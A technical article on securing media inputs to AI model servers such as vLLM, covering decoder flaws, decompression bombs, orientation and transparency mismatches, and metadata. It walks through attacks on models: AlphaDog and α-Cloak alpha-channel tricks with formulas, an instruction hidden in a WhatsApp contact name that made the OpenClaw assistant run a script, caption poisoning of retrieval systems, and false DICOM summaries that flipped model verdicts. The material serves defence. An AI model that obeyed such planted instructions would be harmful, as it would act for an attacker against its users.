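Vulnerability scanners commonly compare the packages installed on a machine with records like MITRE's. On a vLLM server, the Python package list includes OpenCV under its own version number, and the operating system's list includes the system's copy of FFmpeg, if there is one. The copy of FFmpeg inside the OpenCV package appears on neither list, so a scanner that uses only these lists can't match it to a record. Updating the operating system doesn't replace that copy, only the system's.

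Version numbers can also make a repaired program look vulnerable. Linux distributions often backport security fixes, which means they keep an old version of a program and add only the fix. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists a backported fix for Ubuntu 24.04, in a package still numbered FFmpeg 6.1.1. By October 2025, Ubuntu had decided not to provide a fix for the 18.04, 20.04 and 22.04 releases, giving the reason "backport too intrusive". A scanner that looks only for FFmpeg below 8.0 would flag the repaired 24.04 package and miss the vulnerable copy in OpenCV.

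The public records for the vLLM flaw are confusing too. NVD classifies it only as sensitive information in a log file, which covers the leaked address but not the overflow. OSV lists OpenJPEG, a separate JPEG 2000 library, among the affected components, but MITRE places the overflow in FFmpeg's own decoder. An operator who updated only OpenJPEG would probably have left the server vulnerable.

### AI systems that find decoder flaws

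A missing backport in an image library led to an intrusion in 2026. Researchers at the security company Hacktron wanted to find a way into OpenAI and began with its public help forum, which runs on Discourse. Discourse checked most uploaded images with a library that didn't support HEIF, so it sent HEIF files to ImageMagick, which used libheif to decode them.

rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), in *Hacking OpenAI*, recount that they gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the Discourse system and asked it to inspect the installed libheif package. The model found that the package, which came from the Linux distribution Debian, lacked some security fixes. libheif's developers had changed the vulnerable code the year before, but had not described the change as a security fix. Two days after starting their review, the researchers were running code on the forum's server. They then used a separate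 flaw in OpenAI's login system to enter employees' ChatGPT accounts, and through one of these they submitted a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code repository.

The forum was not a model pipeline, and without the login flaw the intrusion would have ended there. The first step could still work against any AI service that accepts iPhone photos and decodes them with the same libraries. Hacktron's *HEIF Heist* extends the investigation to Slack, Meta, GitHub Enterprise and the web framework Next.js, and reports that AI agents cut the time to develop a working attack to between one and three days. Hacktron sells security testing and has an interest in such figures, though Discourse and GitHub have published fixes for the flaws in their products. Some of its attacks succeeded only after thousands of uploads, so an operator who counts failed image decodes for each account would have a good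 chance of noticing them.

Other researchers are looking for missing backports systematically. In the podcast episode *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) says that finding fixes that are in a project's main code but not in its released versions used to be very hard and is now very easy. The published fix shows where the flaw is, so comparing the two versions makes an attack easier to develop.

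AI systems also find flaws that nobody has fixed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg's H.264 decoder. The decoder used a special number to mark parts of a frame that belonged to no slice (a separately coded region), and a crafted video could give a real slice the same number. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg had already released fixes for some of the model's findings. Most video services have to accept H.264, so a codec allow-list would not have protected them from this flaw.

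By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The published entries include flaws in the image libraries ImageMagick, OpenEXR and libvips. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a heap overflow in one of FFmpeg's audio decoders. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 candidate findings and confirmed 94% of them, but 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without this check and may include false alarms. Many of the unpatched flaws may also be minor or only recently reported. Even so, maintainers have far more reports than they have fixed, and attackers can search the same code with similar tools.

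In October 2026, Pillow 13.0.0 fixed a large number of security flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python’s Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026) reported no known attacks that used them. In the worst case, opening a crafted file in the obscure FlashPix format could run an attacker's command if an optional package was installed. A server that restricted Pillow to JPEG and PNG would have been safe from that file, but it would still have needed the update for CVE-2026-112403, which involves making a thumbnail of a crafted lossless JPEG. Anthropic found that flaw with Claude. The advisory for the flaw reports a crash but no code execution.

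A third flaw, in Pillow since 2013, shows a risk in the advice to re-encode every upload into a canonical form. It overflowed a buffer when a program saved a compressed TIFF to memory, as a service does when it converts an upload to TIFF and returns the result. Re-encoding runs complex code on the attacker's data, so the output format should be simple, and the encoder needs updates as much as the decoder does.

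### Small files that fill the memory

An attacker who can't corrupt a decoder may still be able to stop the service with a valid file. A decompression bomb is a small file that becomes enormous when a program decodes it. For an image, the memory required is

width × height × channels × bytes per value,

and the size of the compressed file doesn't appear in the formula. Sound works the same way, with duration multiplied by sample rate in place of width and height. The table gives some decoded sizes, at one byte per colour value and four bytes per sound sample.

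| Input | Calculation | Decoded size |
|---|---|---|
| The receipt photo from a phone | 4,032 × 3,024 × 3 | 37 MB |
| The largest colour image Pillow opens by default | 178,956,970 × 3 | 537 MB |
| 5,000 video frames of 640 by 480 pixels | 5,000 × 640 × 480 × 3 | 4.6 GB |
| 8.7 hours of single-channel sound at 48,000 samples a second | 31,320 × 48,000 × 4 | 6.0 GB |
| A colour image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels | 50,000 × 50,000 × 3 | 7.5 GB |

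PNG compression can shrink repetitive data by a factor of about 1,000, so a blank version of the last image would fit in a file of about 7 MB. A few hundred kilobytes would be enough if the file stored one bit per pixel and the server later expanded it to full colour. Newer formats compress blank areas even better. In *Decompression Bomb*, an AI-written technical note, nchika (2026) measured a WebP file of 16,383 by 16,383 pixels at 10.3 KB. At three bytes per pixel, it decodes to about 805 MB, more than 75,000 times its compressed size. Any upload size limit that allows ordinary photos would also allow such a file.

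Pillow therefore limits the number of pixels. Its default threshold is 89,478,485 pixels, the number that fits into 256 MiB at three bytes each. Above that, Pillow issues a warning and continues, but above twice that number (178,956,970), it raises an error instead of opening the image. The image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels has 14 times as many pixels as this upper threshold, so Pillow rejects it as soon as it has read the dimensions in the header. vLLM's default limit for images is the same as Pillow's upper threshold.

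An image between the two default thresholds triggers a warning but is still decoded, unless the developer has configured Python to treat the warning as an error. The limit also applies to each image separately, so twenty simultaneous requests, each with an image just below the upper threshold, need about 10.7 GB, and more if the program makes a second copy while converting the colours.

Some data in Pillow bypassed the pixel count. FITS, a format for astronomical images, can contain compressed data, and Pillow's *12.2.0 (2026-04-01)* (2026) explains that the library had decompressed it without any limit since version 10.3.0. Pillow's *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026) describes the same mistake in the library's PDF parser, present since version 5.1.0. Both releases also fixed endless loops, including one in which a negative length in an EPS file repeatedly sent Pillow backwards through the file.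 A file like that uses up processor time instead of memory, so a pixel limit has no effect on it.

### When a limit measures the wrong thing

vLLM's speech transcription service had a size limit that an attacker could satisfy and still exhaust the server. It rejected uploads above 25 MB, but for CVE-2026-54233 an attacker could stay within that limit by using Opus, a codec that compresses speech very strongly. At 6,000 bits a second, a 25 MB file holds about 8.7 hours of sound. According to Corgea, decoding it produced about 5.7 GB of samples, or 232 times the size of the upload. (The table's 6.0 GB is the same quantity in decimal units.) The code collected the samples in small pieces and then joined them into one array, so for a while it held two copies. Memory use peaked at 14.9 GB, roughly 600 times the upload.

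The advisory's summary attributes all 14.9 GB to decoded sound, but its details support only 11.4 GB, for two copies of the sound. The rest was presumably the program itself and its working data. Peak memory use matters most to an operator, because the operating system may stop the process once memory runs out. vLLM had a 30-second limit on clip length, but applied it only after decoding the whole file, which was about a thousand times longer than the limit. The same recording would reach the current limit of 256 MiB of decoded audio after about 23 minutes.

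Red Hat's *CVE-2026-55646* (2026) reports that vLLM 0.22.0 to 0.23.0 checked the 25 MB limit on compressed audio only after reading the entire uploaded file into memory. An attacker could therefore exhaust memory with a large upload, even if it wasn't highly compressed. Version 0.24.0 fixed this.

vLLM's normal video decoder applied a default limit of 32 frames, but its route for video sent as separate JPEG images, labelled "video/jpeg", did not. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-144* (2026) reports that the code for this route, from version 0.7.0 until 0.19.0, decoded every image it received. One request could contain thousands. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-34755 vulnerability details* gives the example of 5,000 frames at 640 by 480 pixels, which take up 4.6 GB. At that size, 32 frames would have needed about 29 MB.

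This flaw has two CVE numbers. GitHub reserved the first on 30 March 2026 and published it on 6 April (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-34755*, 2026). Huntr, a site that pays for reports of flaws in AI software, reserved the second on 3 April and published it on 11 June (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-5497*, 2026). Neither record refers to the other, but both describe the same missing check in the same function, so they are almost certainly duplicates.

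NVD's *CVE-2026-5497 Detail* (2026) lists vLLM "0.8.0 and later" as vulnerable and gives no fixed version, so a scanner that relies on it may keep reporting a server that has the fix. GitHub's record gives a severity score of 6.5, which assumes that the attacker needs some access rights, while cve.yack.one's *CVE-2026-5497* gives huntr's score of 7.5, which assumes none. The higher score fits a default vLLM installation, which has no login, and the lower one fits a server that requires an API key. An operator can check whether a server has the fix by sending 33 tiny frames through the "video/jpeg" route and seeing whether the server enforces its limit.

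### Limits, error messages and updates

The decoder should enforce limits on decoded size while it works. The program should check the header first, because this takes almost no computation and catches oversized files with accurate headers. Since a header can be false, the program also has to count the decoder's output and stop when the total reaches the limit. For audio this means counting samples as they arrive, before joining them, and for video it means counting frames and pixels.

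The limit for one file should follow from the memory available to the whole server. If c is the largest decoded size of a file, k the number of copies that exist at once and n the number of files the server decodes simultaneously, then

n × k × c ≤ M,

where M is the memory set aside for decoding. A service that reads receipts could reduce its image limit to 50 million pixels, about four times the size of the phone photo. Each image would then need at most 150 MB, or 300 MB with a second copy, and 6 GB would be enough for 20 images at a time. Further requests would have to wait. With Pillow's default upper threshold, the same memory would be enough for only five.

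All media should reach the decoder through the same function, whether it arrives as a link, as data in the request, as an uploaded file or in a queued job. vLLM's frame limit failed because two functions handled video and only one of them counted frames. A simple test is to send the same oversized file by each route and compare the results. Decoding also needs a time limit because a decoder can get stuck in an endless loop. The server can enforce this limit reliably only if the decoder runs in a separate process, since Python often can't interrupt compiled code that is stuck. Running the decoder separately is also a first step towards sandboxing it.

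Error messages to users should be short and fixed, such as "The server could not read this image", with a reference number that lets staff find the details in a protected log. This would have prevented the first half of the attack on vLLM, but memory contents can leak in other ways. JuliaLang's *JLSEC-2026-1096* describes two libheif bugs that copied parts of a server's memory into the pixels of the decoded image. Anyone who could download the converted image could recover the data, including addresses that defeat ASLR. A model server that returns only text is harder to attack this way, but an application that shows users a thumbnail of their upload is as exposed as any other website.

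Updates have to reach the copy of the library that the pipeline runs. OpenCV and Pillow can print a report of the libraries built into them, and an operator can compare those versions with the security notices for FFmpeg, libheif and OpenJPEG instead of waiting for an advisory that mentions vLLM. If the application runs in a container image, a packaged copy of the program with all its libraries, the operator usually has to rebuild that image. For the forum software Discourse, rootxharsh and colleagues warn that an update through the web interface may leave the old libheif in place, and that administrators who host the forum themselves need to rebuild the installation.

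## Orientation, transparency and animation: when the model sees a different picture

A decoder can work correctly and still return a different picture from the one a person sees on screen. Besides pixels, an image file can contain display instructions, for example to rotate the picture or let the page behind it show through. Browsers and photo viewers generally apply these instructions, but a script that loads images for a model often reads only the pixels, because common loading functions leave the programmer to apply the instructions. The limits and updates that protect a decoder don't prevent this mismatch, because the file is valid and of ordinary size.

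### Instructions for displaying a picture

| Instruction | What the file contains | What a viewer does | What the model gets if the loader ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | An EXIF tag with a value from 1 to 8 | Turns or mirrors the picture | A sideways, upside-down or mirrored picture |
| Alpha channel | An opacity value for every pixel | Blends each pixel with the background | The stored colours, including those of invisible pixels |
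| tRNS entry | A short list of transparent colours in a PNG | Lets the background show through those colours | Solid areas in those colours |
| Colour profile | A definition of the colours the numbers stand for | Converts the numbers for the screen | Shifted colours or brightness |
| Several frames | A series of pictures in a GIF or animated PNG | Plays them in order | Usually only the first one |

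An orientation value of 1 leaves the picture unchanged, 3 means a half turn, and 6 and 8 mean quarter turns. The other four values involve mirroring. The orientation tag only rearranges existing pixels, so an attacker can't use it to add anything to a picture, but can use it to change the picture's meaning. A half turn makes a 6 into a 9 and reverses an arrow, and mirroring an X-ray swaps left and right.

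PNG files can store transparency in a full alpha channel or, to save space, in a tRNS entry. In a greyscale or full-colour PNG, the tRNS entry makes a single shade or colour completely transparent. In a PNG with a palette, it can give each palette colour its own opacity, so these files can also contain partly transparent areas.

Colour profiles usually cause smaller errors. Many phones save photos with a profile in which full red is more vivid than in sRGB, the usual standard on the web. A loader that ignores the profile passes on slightly dull colours, which rarely matters. But a profile can define an extreme brightness curve, and an attacker could use one to make faint text disappear in a viewer that applies it. vLLM's loading code doesn't apply profiles. The weakness is plausible, but neither the vLLM advisory nor the two transparency studies below test it.

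Viewers also differ in whether they apply the orientation tag. Portis (2020), in *EXIF orientation info in PNGs isn't used for image-orientation*, reported that WebKit, Safari's browser engine, applied the tag in JPEG files but not in PNG files. Two people using different viewers could therefore see the same PNG at different angles, and a loader can match only one of those angles.

### Three problems in one vLLM advisory

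CVE-2026-12491, made public in June 2026, covers orientation, transparency and animation in vLLM's image loader. The missing orientation step is the simplest of the three, since Pillow has a function for it that the loader never called. vLLM had a resizing function with an option to rotate the picture, but according to OSV, nothing outside the project's tests seemed to use it.

The repaired loader rotates the picture before converting it, which can cause a new mismatch in applications that use the model to locate objects. The model gives coordinates for the upright picture, so an application that draws a box on the unrotated original will put it in the wrong place.

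The transparency problem was harder to notice because vLLM already handled the most familiar case. It placed images with red, green, blue and alpha channels (RGBA) on a background. Other image types went to Pillow's general conversion function, which converted them to RGB without a background. According to OSV, this affected palette, greyscale and colour images with a tRNS entry, and greyscale images with a full alpha channel. The model could therefore see text in a transparent colour that a person would not.

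vLLM's current code has a function that recognises all of these types. One case may still get past it. In the vLLM loader from July 2026, after the repair, the first line of the conversion step returns any picture that is already in RGB form. A colour PNG with a tRNS entry is in RGB form, so the loader would return it before the transparency check. The other types do continue to the repaired conversion. An operator can test this with a small PNG in which one colour is transparent, by saving the picture that the loader passes on and checking whether the background has replaced that colour.

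Pillow loads only the first frame of a GIF or animated PNG unless the program loads the others. An animation can show its first frame for a fraction of a second and its second frame for much longer, so a moderation service could approve it after checking only the part that viewers barely see. An animated PNG can also include a separate still image for programs that don't support animation. Pillow treats that image as the first frame, although a browser that plays the animation never shows it.

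The July loader still has no step for later frames, so the fix seems to cover only orientation and transparency. How to handle those frames is partly a design question, because a model that accepts one still picture can't receive a whole animation. The service should at least reject the file or tell the user which frame it used.

The flaw has a CVSS score of 4.8 out of 10. The attack needs no login, but it is rated as difficult, with limited damage to the server's data and availability. The difficulty rating is odd for the orientation problem, since an ordinary phone photo can trigger it. The score also can't reflect what an application does with the model's answer. A wrong description of a holiday photo is harmless, but hidden text could be a serious problem in an assistant that can send email.

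Public records differ on the type of flaw and the version that fixes it. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) classifies it as an interpretation conflict (CWE-436), while Mend.io's *CVE-2026-12491* (2026) lists both CWE-436 and CWE-115, misinterpretation of input. The official MITRE record uses CWE-115, so a search of official records for CWE-436 alone would miss this flaw.

| Record | Last update | What it gives as the fix |
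|---|---|---|
| Red Hat's bug report | 17 June 2026 | Nothing |
| GitLab | 18 June 2026 | No solution available |
| MITRE | 7 July 2026 | Versions from 0.11.0 up to, but not including, 0.24.0 are affected |
| OSV | 13 July 2026 | 0.23.0 is the last affected version |
| Mend.io | 29 November 2026 | Update to 0.24.0 |

The likely explanation is timing. Snyk's *Interpretation Conflict Affecting vllm package, versions [0.11.0,]* (2026), published on 18 June, states that the developers had added the fix to the main code but not yet released it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12491 vllm* (2026) and GitLab's entry date from the same two days. Operators should require at least 0.24.0, even if a scanner using an old record reports that no fix exists.

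### AlphaDog: one file, two pictures

The vLLM advisory compares its tRNS problem to AlphaDog, an attack on software that discards the alpha channel. Xia and Chen presented it at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2025. The attacker stores the picture meant for the model in the colour channels, then chooses alpha values that make a person see a different picture.

With brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and A for opacity, the blending formula becomes

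seen = A × stored + (1 − A) × background.

On a white background, the attacker can solve this for the opacity:

A = (1 − seen) / (1 − stored).

Suppose an attacker wants the model to receive a dark pixel of 0.2 and a person to see a light one of 0.8. Then A = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The viewer shows 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, and a program that drops the alpha channel reads 0.2. The same pixel looks different in programs with other backgrounds. The next table shows the results for the backgrounds Xia and Chen measured, with black added for comparison.

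| Program | Background | Brightness of the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, Safari, Firefox and most thumbnails | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Preview on a Mac | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Photos on Windows 10 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| A viewer with a black background | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| A loader that drops alpha | None | 0.20 |

Opacity can't exceed 1, so the stored pixel can't be lighter than the one the person should see. A grey background also makes traces of the stored picture visible. For example, if two pixels should both look like 0.8, but one is stored as 0 and the other as 0.8, they match on white but appear as 0.47 and 0.80 on Preview's grey background. Xia and Chen therefore keep the stored picture at 0.2 or darker, which reduces the difference in this example to 0.02.

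That limit works less well on the darker grey of Windows 10 Photos than on white, where the attack is convincing. Two pixels that should both have a brightness of 0.2 can appear there as 0.05 and 0.20, a difference that could reveal an outline. Xia and Chen report a mean squared error below 0.08 on grey backgrounds and take this as evidence that the attack stays hidden. But an error of 0.08 corresponds to a typical brightness difference of 0.28, which is easy to see, so the attack may not stay hidden on backgrounds other than white.

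Xia and Chen tested 6,500 attack images on 100 image recognition systems, 80 of them open-source and 20 commercial cloud services. Of these, 98 discarded the alpha channel. ChatGPT with GPT-4 read a speed limit of 20 as 75, and Amazon's Rekognition identified Barack Obama, with 99.9% confidence, in a picture that people saw as Joe Biden. The other two systems, Google's Bard and Cloud Vision, placed the picture on a black or white background. Xia and Chen made separate images for systems that do this and report a 100% success rate across all 100 systems.

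The attack succeeds so often partly because it doesn't have to confuse the model, which receives a clear picture of whatever the attacker chose. The 100 systems also have a lot in common. Nineteen of the 80 open-source ones are versions of a single object detector, YOLOv3, and most of the 80 read images with OpenCV, TensorFlow or Pillow. The experiment mainly shows that developers who used a few popular libraries had made the same mistake. The attack takes about 13 milliseconds per image on a basic laptop.

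Twenty people aged 18 to 45 looked at attack images, and all identified the harmless picture without noticing anything wrong. This supports the claim that a casual viewer won't notice the attack, but it is weaker evidence about trained reviewers or people who open the same file in several programs.

AlphaDog works only on greyscale pictures or grey parts of colour pictures, because a pixel has one opacity value for all three colour channels and an arbitrary colour change would need a different value for each. This limit offers little protection against prompt injection, since black text on a white page is already greyscale. An AlphaDog picture needs only a grey value and an opacity value per pixel, and PNG has a format that stores just those two. Before it was fixed, vLLM discarded the alpha channel in this format, so it was probably vulnerable to AlphaDog even though it handled RGBA images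 correctly.

Xia and Chen also propose a detector. It removes the alpha channel to get the version the model receives, then places the original image on backgrounds in 256 shades of grey to get versions a person might see. It compares the model's version with each of the others using histograms, which count the pixels at each brightness, and flags the file if any pair overlaps by less than 5%. The detector correctly classified 1,000 ordinary PNG files and 1,000 attack images.

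The detector would probably miss small changes. For example, a white page could have black words stored in fully transparent pixels that cover 3% of its area. The other 97% is identical in both versions, so the overlap is far above the threshold. On a white background, the words would stay hidden, although Xia and Chen argue that a large overlap would expose the hidden picture. Placing the image on a background before the model receives it is simpler than using the detector and removes these words whatever their size.

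The tests covered products from 2023 and early 2024, several of which have since changed or disappeared. Xia and Chen told Google, Amazon and Microsoft about the problem, and report that the companies were working on it. Nobody seems to have published a retest of all 100 systems, so 98 is not a good estimate for today's services. The closest later evidence is a 2025 test of one Google model with video.

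### α-Cloak: the same trick in video

Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, extended the attack to video under the name α-Cloak. Most video players show transparent areas on black, which makes the background term zero and leaves

seen = A × stored, so A = seen / stored.

The hidden video now has to be lighter than the visible one, the reverse of AlphaDog. To show a person 0.2 while the model receives 0.8, the attacker again sets A to 0.25. A player with a white background would show that pixel as 0.95, so the attack fails in iPhone Photos, which Yi and colleagues found uses a white background. To ensure the hidden video is never darker than the visible one, they limited the visible video to at most 40% of full brightness and the hidden one to at least 40%. A person therefore sees a rather dim, black-and-white video.

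The file format also limits the attack. WebM, HEVC and one version of Apple's ProRes can carry an alpha channel, but Yi and colleagues list MP4, AVI and WMV as formats that can't. Saving the attack video in one of those discards the transparency, so people and models then receive the same colours. α-Cloak therefore poses little risk to a service that accepts only H.264 video in MP4 files, a restriction many services could adopt.

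The team combined ten visible street recordings with ten hidden ones and ran five object detectors on the results. In every case, the detected objects matched the hidden recording best. Similarity scores averaged 44% for the hidden recording and 8% for the visible one. The team attributes the modest gap to the street scenes resembling each other.

A larger test used 6,660 combined clips and Open-VCLIP, a model that matches videos to text labels. The model's first choice was the hidden clip's label 71.56% of the time and the visible clip's label 0.06% of the time, so it almost never recognised what a person would have seen. Yi and colleagues claim a 100% success rate in all scenarios, but these figures don't support that if success means naming the hidden action. The model may simply have misclassified some of the dull, greyscale clips.

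Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also described the hidden scene in the three examples the team published. Three examples can't establish a success rate, but they show that a major commercial model still had the problem with video more than a year after the AlphaDog tests.

Moderation services and assistants are more realistic targets than self-driving cars because they accept files from strangers. Yi and colleagues present cars as a possible target, but that seems unlikely because a car's cameras don't normally produce video with an alpha channel, so the attacker would have to get a prepared file into the system some other way.

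### The same fault without an attacker

Orientation errors also happen by accident, and a research project in 2026 had to withdraw results because of one. Hill (2026), in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, studied how commercial image models change the pictures they receive. The script preparing the inputs opened each photo with Pillow and converted it to RGB without applying the orientation tag, as vLLM had done.

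In one experiment, Gemini was asked 15 times to reproduce the same photo exactly. The photo reached Gemini sideways, and in four cases Gemini turned it upright. The script then compared the upright results with the sideways photo and calculated a similarity near or below zero. This made the brightness seem inverted, which Hill at first interpreted as a distinct behavior that the model sometimes shows.

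Hill then checked the orientation tags of the whole collection. Of the 100 images used in the early experiments, 28 needed rotating or mirroring, and 27 of those needed the same quarter turn. In the full pool, 121 of 726 images (16.7%) needed rotating or mirroring. These rates come from one researcher's collection, and a service that receives mostly screenshots would get far fewer such images. Still, they suggest that a test set of a few dozen phone photos would usually expose the fault.

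Hill retracted two experiments, prepared the 28 images again and reran a third, which tested whether a program could detect altered images. With no false alarms allowed, the detection rate rose from 99% to 100%, so the error had made a real effect look slightly weaker. Hill did not rerun the early tests on commercial models, in which 7% to 16% of images were affected, but argues that their main findings would still hold. The larger final experiment had used a correct loader from the start.

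Hill noticed the mistake when preparing a figure, after code review and automated tests had missed it. Until then, the project had compared images only through numerical scores, which can hide this kind of fault because a sideways picture still produces a valid number.

*UI/jpeg exif orientation* describes the same problem in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. The image library ignored EXIF data, so phone photos reached the model unrotated. The fix uses the browser to rotate the photo before the web interface sends it. Programs that send images directly to the server still have to rotate them themselves.

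### A safe loading order

These faults are easier to avoid if one function performs all the display steps in a fixed order and the rest of the application uses its result.

1. Open the file with a list of permitted formats and check its dimensions. vLLM's current code now gives Pillow such a list.
2. Count the frames. Reject animations, or send them through the video pipeline with its limits.
3. Decode the picture and apply the orientation tag once. Then delete the tag, so that no later program turns the picture again. If this step fails, reject the file instead of continuing with an unrotated picture, as vLLM does.
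4. Convert every kind of transparency, including tRNS entries, into a full alpha channel.
5. Use the colour profile to convert the colours to sRGB.
6. Place the picture on an opaque background and keep only the red, green and blue channels.
7. Resize the result.

The loader has to handle transparency before resizing because shrinking a picture mixes neighbouring pixels, and the stored colours of invisible pixels can leak into visible ones. Resizing alone can also reveal a hidden picture, even in a fully opaque image. The loader can remove metadata such as captions and locations once it has used the orientation tag and the colour profile.

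The rest of the application should then stop using the original file. vLLM keeps the original bytes next to the corrected picture, and any later code that decodes those bytes would need to repeat all seven steps.

### Which background to use

Placing a picture on a background solves the problem only if the person sees it on the same one. For a pixel with opacity A, two programs with backgrounds b₁ and b₂ show values that differ by

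(1 − A)(b₁ − b₂).

The difference disappears only if the pixel is opaque or the backgrounds match. With A = 0.25, the value a person sees on a white background and the value a model receives on a black one differ by 0.75, three quarters of the range from black to white. A system that adds a background can therefore still be vulnerable if that background differs from the one the person sees.

White is a reasonable default background for still images because most of the viewers that Xia and Chen examined use it, and black suits video for the same reason. Neither is always right. A white logo designed for dark web pages disappears on white, and a chat application in dark mode may show uploads on black. vLLM's documentation shows how to set the background to black for dark themes, and the code also accepts a different colour for each request. These options help only if the application knows which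 background each user sees.

A better solution is to make an opaque copy of the picture when it arrives and use that copy everywhere. The application shows it to the user before sending it to the model, and moderators review the same copy. The choice of background colour then matters much less for security, because everyone has the same pixels. If the logo has vanished, the user can see that and upload another version. The copy also fixes the orientation, the colours and the choice of frame. It doesn't protect a user who saw the picture earlier on another website and doesn't look at the preview, and the encoder that creates it also needs security updates.

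A service that doesn't need transparency, such as one that reads receipts or ordinary photos, can reject images that have it. The check should look at the opacity values, not just for an alpha channel, because many screenshots have an alpha channel in which every pixel is fully opaque.

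## Captions, location and camera data stored in files

Deleting a photo's metadata after loading is a good default for a program that only needs the picture, but many applications need the metadata too. A photo library searches captions, an expense service may check when and where somebody photographed a receipt, and a hospital system reads a scan's header to identify the body part scanned. Anyone who supplies the file can edit those fields.

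### When a caption reaches the model

Image files can store text in EXIF, IPTC and XMP fields. According to Protectstar, a security software company, IPTC often holds descriptions and keywords, and XMP is an XML-based format that works in many file types. A caption in any of these fields is harmless to a model that receives only pixels. vLLM's image loader doesn't copy the fields into the prompt, so an instruction in the caption of a photo sent straight to vLLM never reaches the language model.

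Text in a file's metadata reaches a model when other software adds it to the prompt. MarkItDown, a Microsoft program that converts files to text, can output an image's title, caption, keywords and GPS position. Glama's *image to markdown* shows the code of a tool that runs MarkItDown for an AI agent. The code guards against command injection, in which crafted input makes the operating system run extra commands, but it returns MarkItDown's output to the agent unchanged. An application can also add a caption directly to the prompt, or save captions in a database that the model searches later. To find out which fields reach the model, an operator can put a different harmless code word in each field, upload the file and search the final prompt for those words.

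The program that reads the fields can have bugs too. MarkItDown uses a separate program, ExifTool, and requires at least version 12.24 because a crafted image could make earlier versions run code hidden in it (CVE-2021-22204).

The closest demonstrated injection used the metadata of chat messages. *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, from the security company Imperva, describes tests on OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people control through apps such as WhatsApp and that can run programs on their computers. The researchers gave a contact a name that included an instruction to download and run a script. WhatsApp showed only the beginning of the name, so a victim who shared the contact with the assistant would not see the rest. The assistant ran the script, which only created an empty file as proof. The attack also worked through the name field of a vCard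 (a standard contact file) and the label of a shared location.

The attack worked because OpenClaw inserted the contact's name and number into the user's message between angle brackets. A name can also contain angle brackets, so the attacker's text could appear to end the contact and continue as the user's own words. ImageMagick had made a similar mistake when it built commands from text in uploaded files. OpenClaw already marked web pages as untrusted content, and version 2026.4.23 moved contact names, vCard fields and location labels into a separate channel for untrusted metadata. The model still reads that text, so the attack is harder but still possible.

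A similar instruction failed when Imperva hid it in the pixels of an image. Imperva thinks models have had more training against that trick. Another possible reason is that the model had to read faint text from a picture, but received the contact name as ordinary text. Imperva describes tests on one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and doesn't give the number of attempts, so the results don't establish a success rate.

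Evidence that an image's own text fields pose a risk is weaker. Snyk's *exif_metadata_analyzer* (2026), a security audit, rates an add-on for AI agents as medium risk because it reads EXIF data from any uploaded image and uses it to set fraud warnings. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *image-metadata-tool* (2026) finds no sign that a similar add-on cleans EXIF text before returning it, but rates the risk low. Both audits base their risk ratings on how the add-ons work, and neither reports an attack.

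People already put instructions for AI systems in web page metadata. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) counted 221 prompt injections in the meta tags of live pages and eight in page titles, spread over 61 hosts. Many were in the tags that chat apps use to build link previews. The count covers web pages rather than media files, and it doesn't show how often models followed the instructions.

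Instructions placed in an EXIF caption would probably work against an assistant that mixes the caption with the user's words, as OpenClaw did with contact names. But documented attacks of this kind on deployed products are hard to find, so a security reviewer should record the risk as plausible and test for it.

### False facts instead of commands

A caption can also mislead a model without giving it any instructions. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, attacked systems that look up pictures and captions before answering a question. Such a system ranks each entry by a score such as

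score = α × (match between question and picture) + (1 − α) × (match between question and caption),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the picture. Suppose α is 0.5 and the correct entry matches the question at 0.3 for its picture and 0.7 for its caption, a score of 0.5. An entry with a less relevant picture, at 0.2, still wins with 0.55 if its caption matches at 0.9.

The attacker leaves every picture unchanged. A language model writes many captions containing a false answer. The attacker discards those that fit the picture too poorly and adds the remaining caption closest to the question to the database. With one caption per question, the attack succeeded up to 91% of the time on one set of questions and 66% on another. Checking whether captions matched their pictures barely helped, probably because the attacker had already discarded poor matches.

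The attacker has to predict the question, though. The systems used two older models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, and even without an attack the best combination answered only about 60% of the first set correctly and 39% of the second. The 91% is therefore a poor estimate for current products. The captions were stored in a database beside the pictures, so the result applies to file metadata only if an application imports its captions from uploaded files.

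A false metadata field can also mislead current models. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (Avelar, 2026) tested models on 60 pairs of chest scans, with slices removed or shifted in one scan of each pair. The models had to reject any pair that didn't cover the same part of the chest. The study then added a false summary of the DICOM header that described the damaged pair as complete.

The effect depended heavily on when the summary arrived. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 2% of the damaged pairs it had rejected from the image alone when the summary came with the image, and 91% when it came after the model's answer. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 the share rose from 0% to 21%, or to 71% if the summary came from a tool instead of a user. Asking models to confirm their decisions without a summary reversed none of 1,072 correct rejections, so the summary caused the change. An agent that looks at a picture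 and then calls a metadata tool would also receive the information after the image.

One sentence telling the model to trust the image if the two disagreed cut these reversals to 9% or less. It didn't help with the opposite error, where a false summary that described an intact pair as cut short still made Haiku reject about 95% of the pairs it had accepted. Haiku was a poor checker even without the summary, rejecting 55% of intact pairs from the image alone. A simple program that compared the pixels missed one damaged view out of 360. Where software can calculate the answer from the image data, there is no need to give the model the field.

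### Camera traces in the pixels

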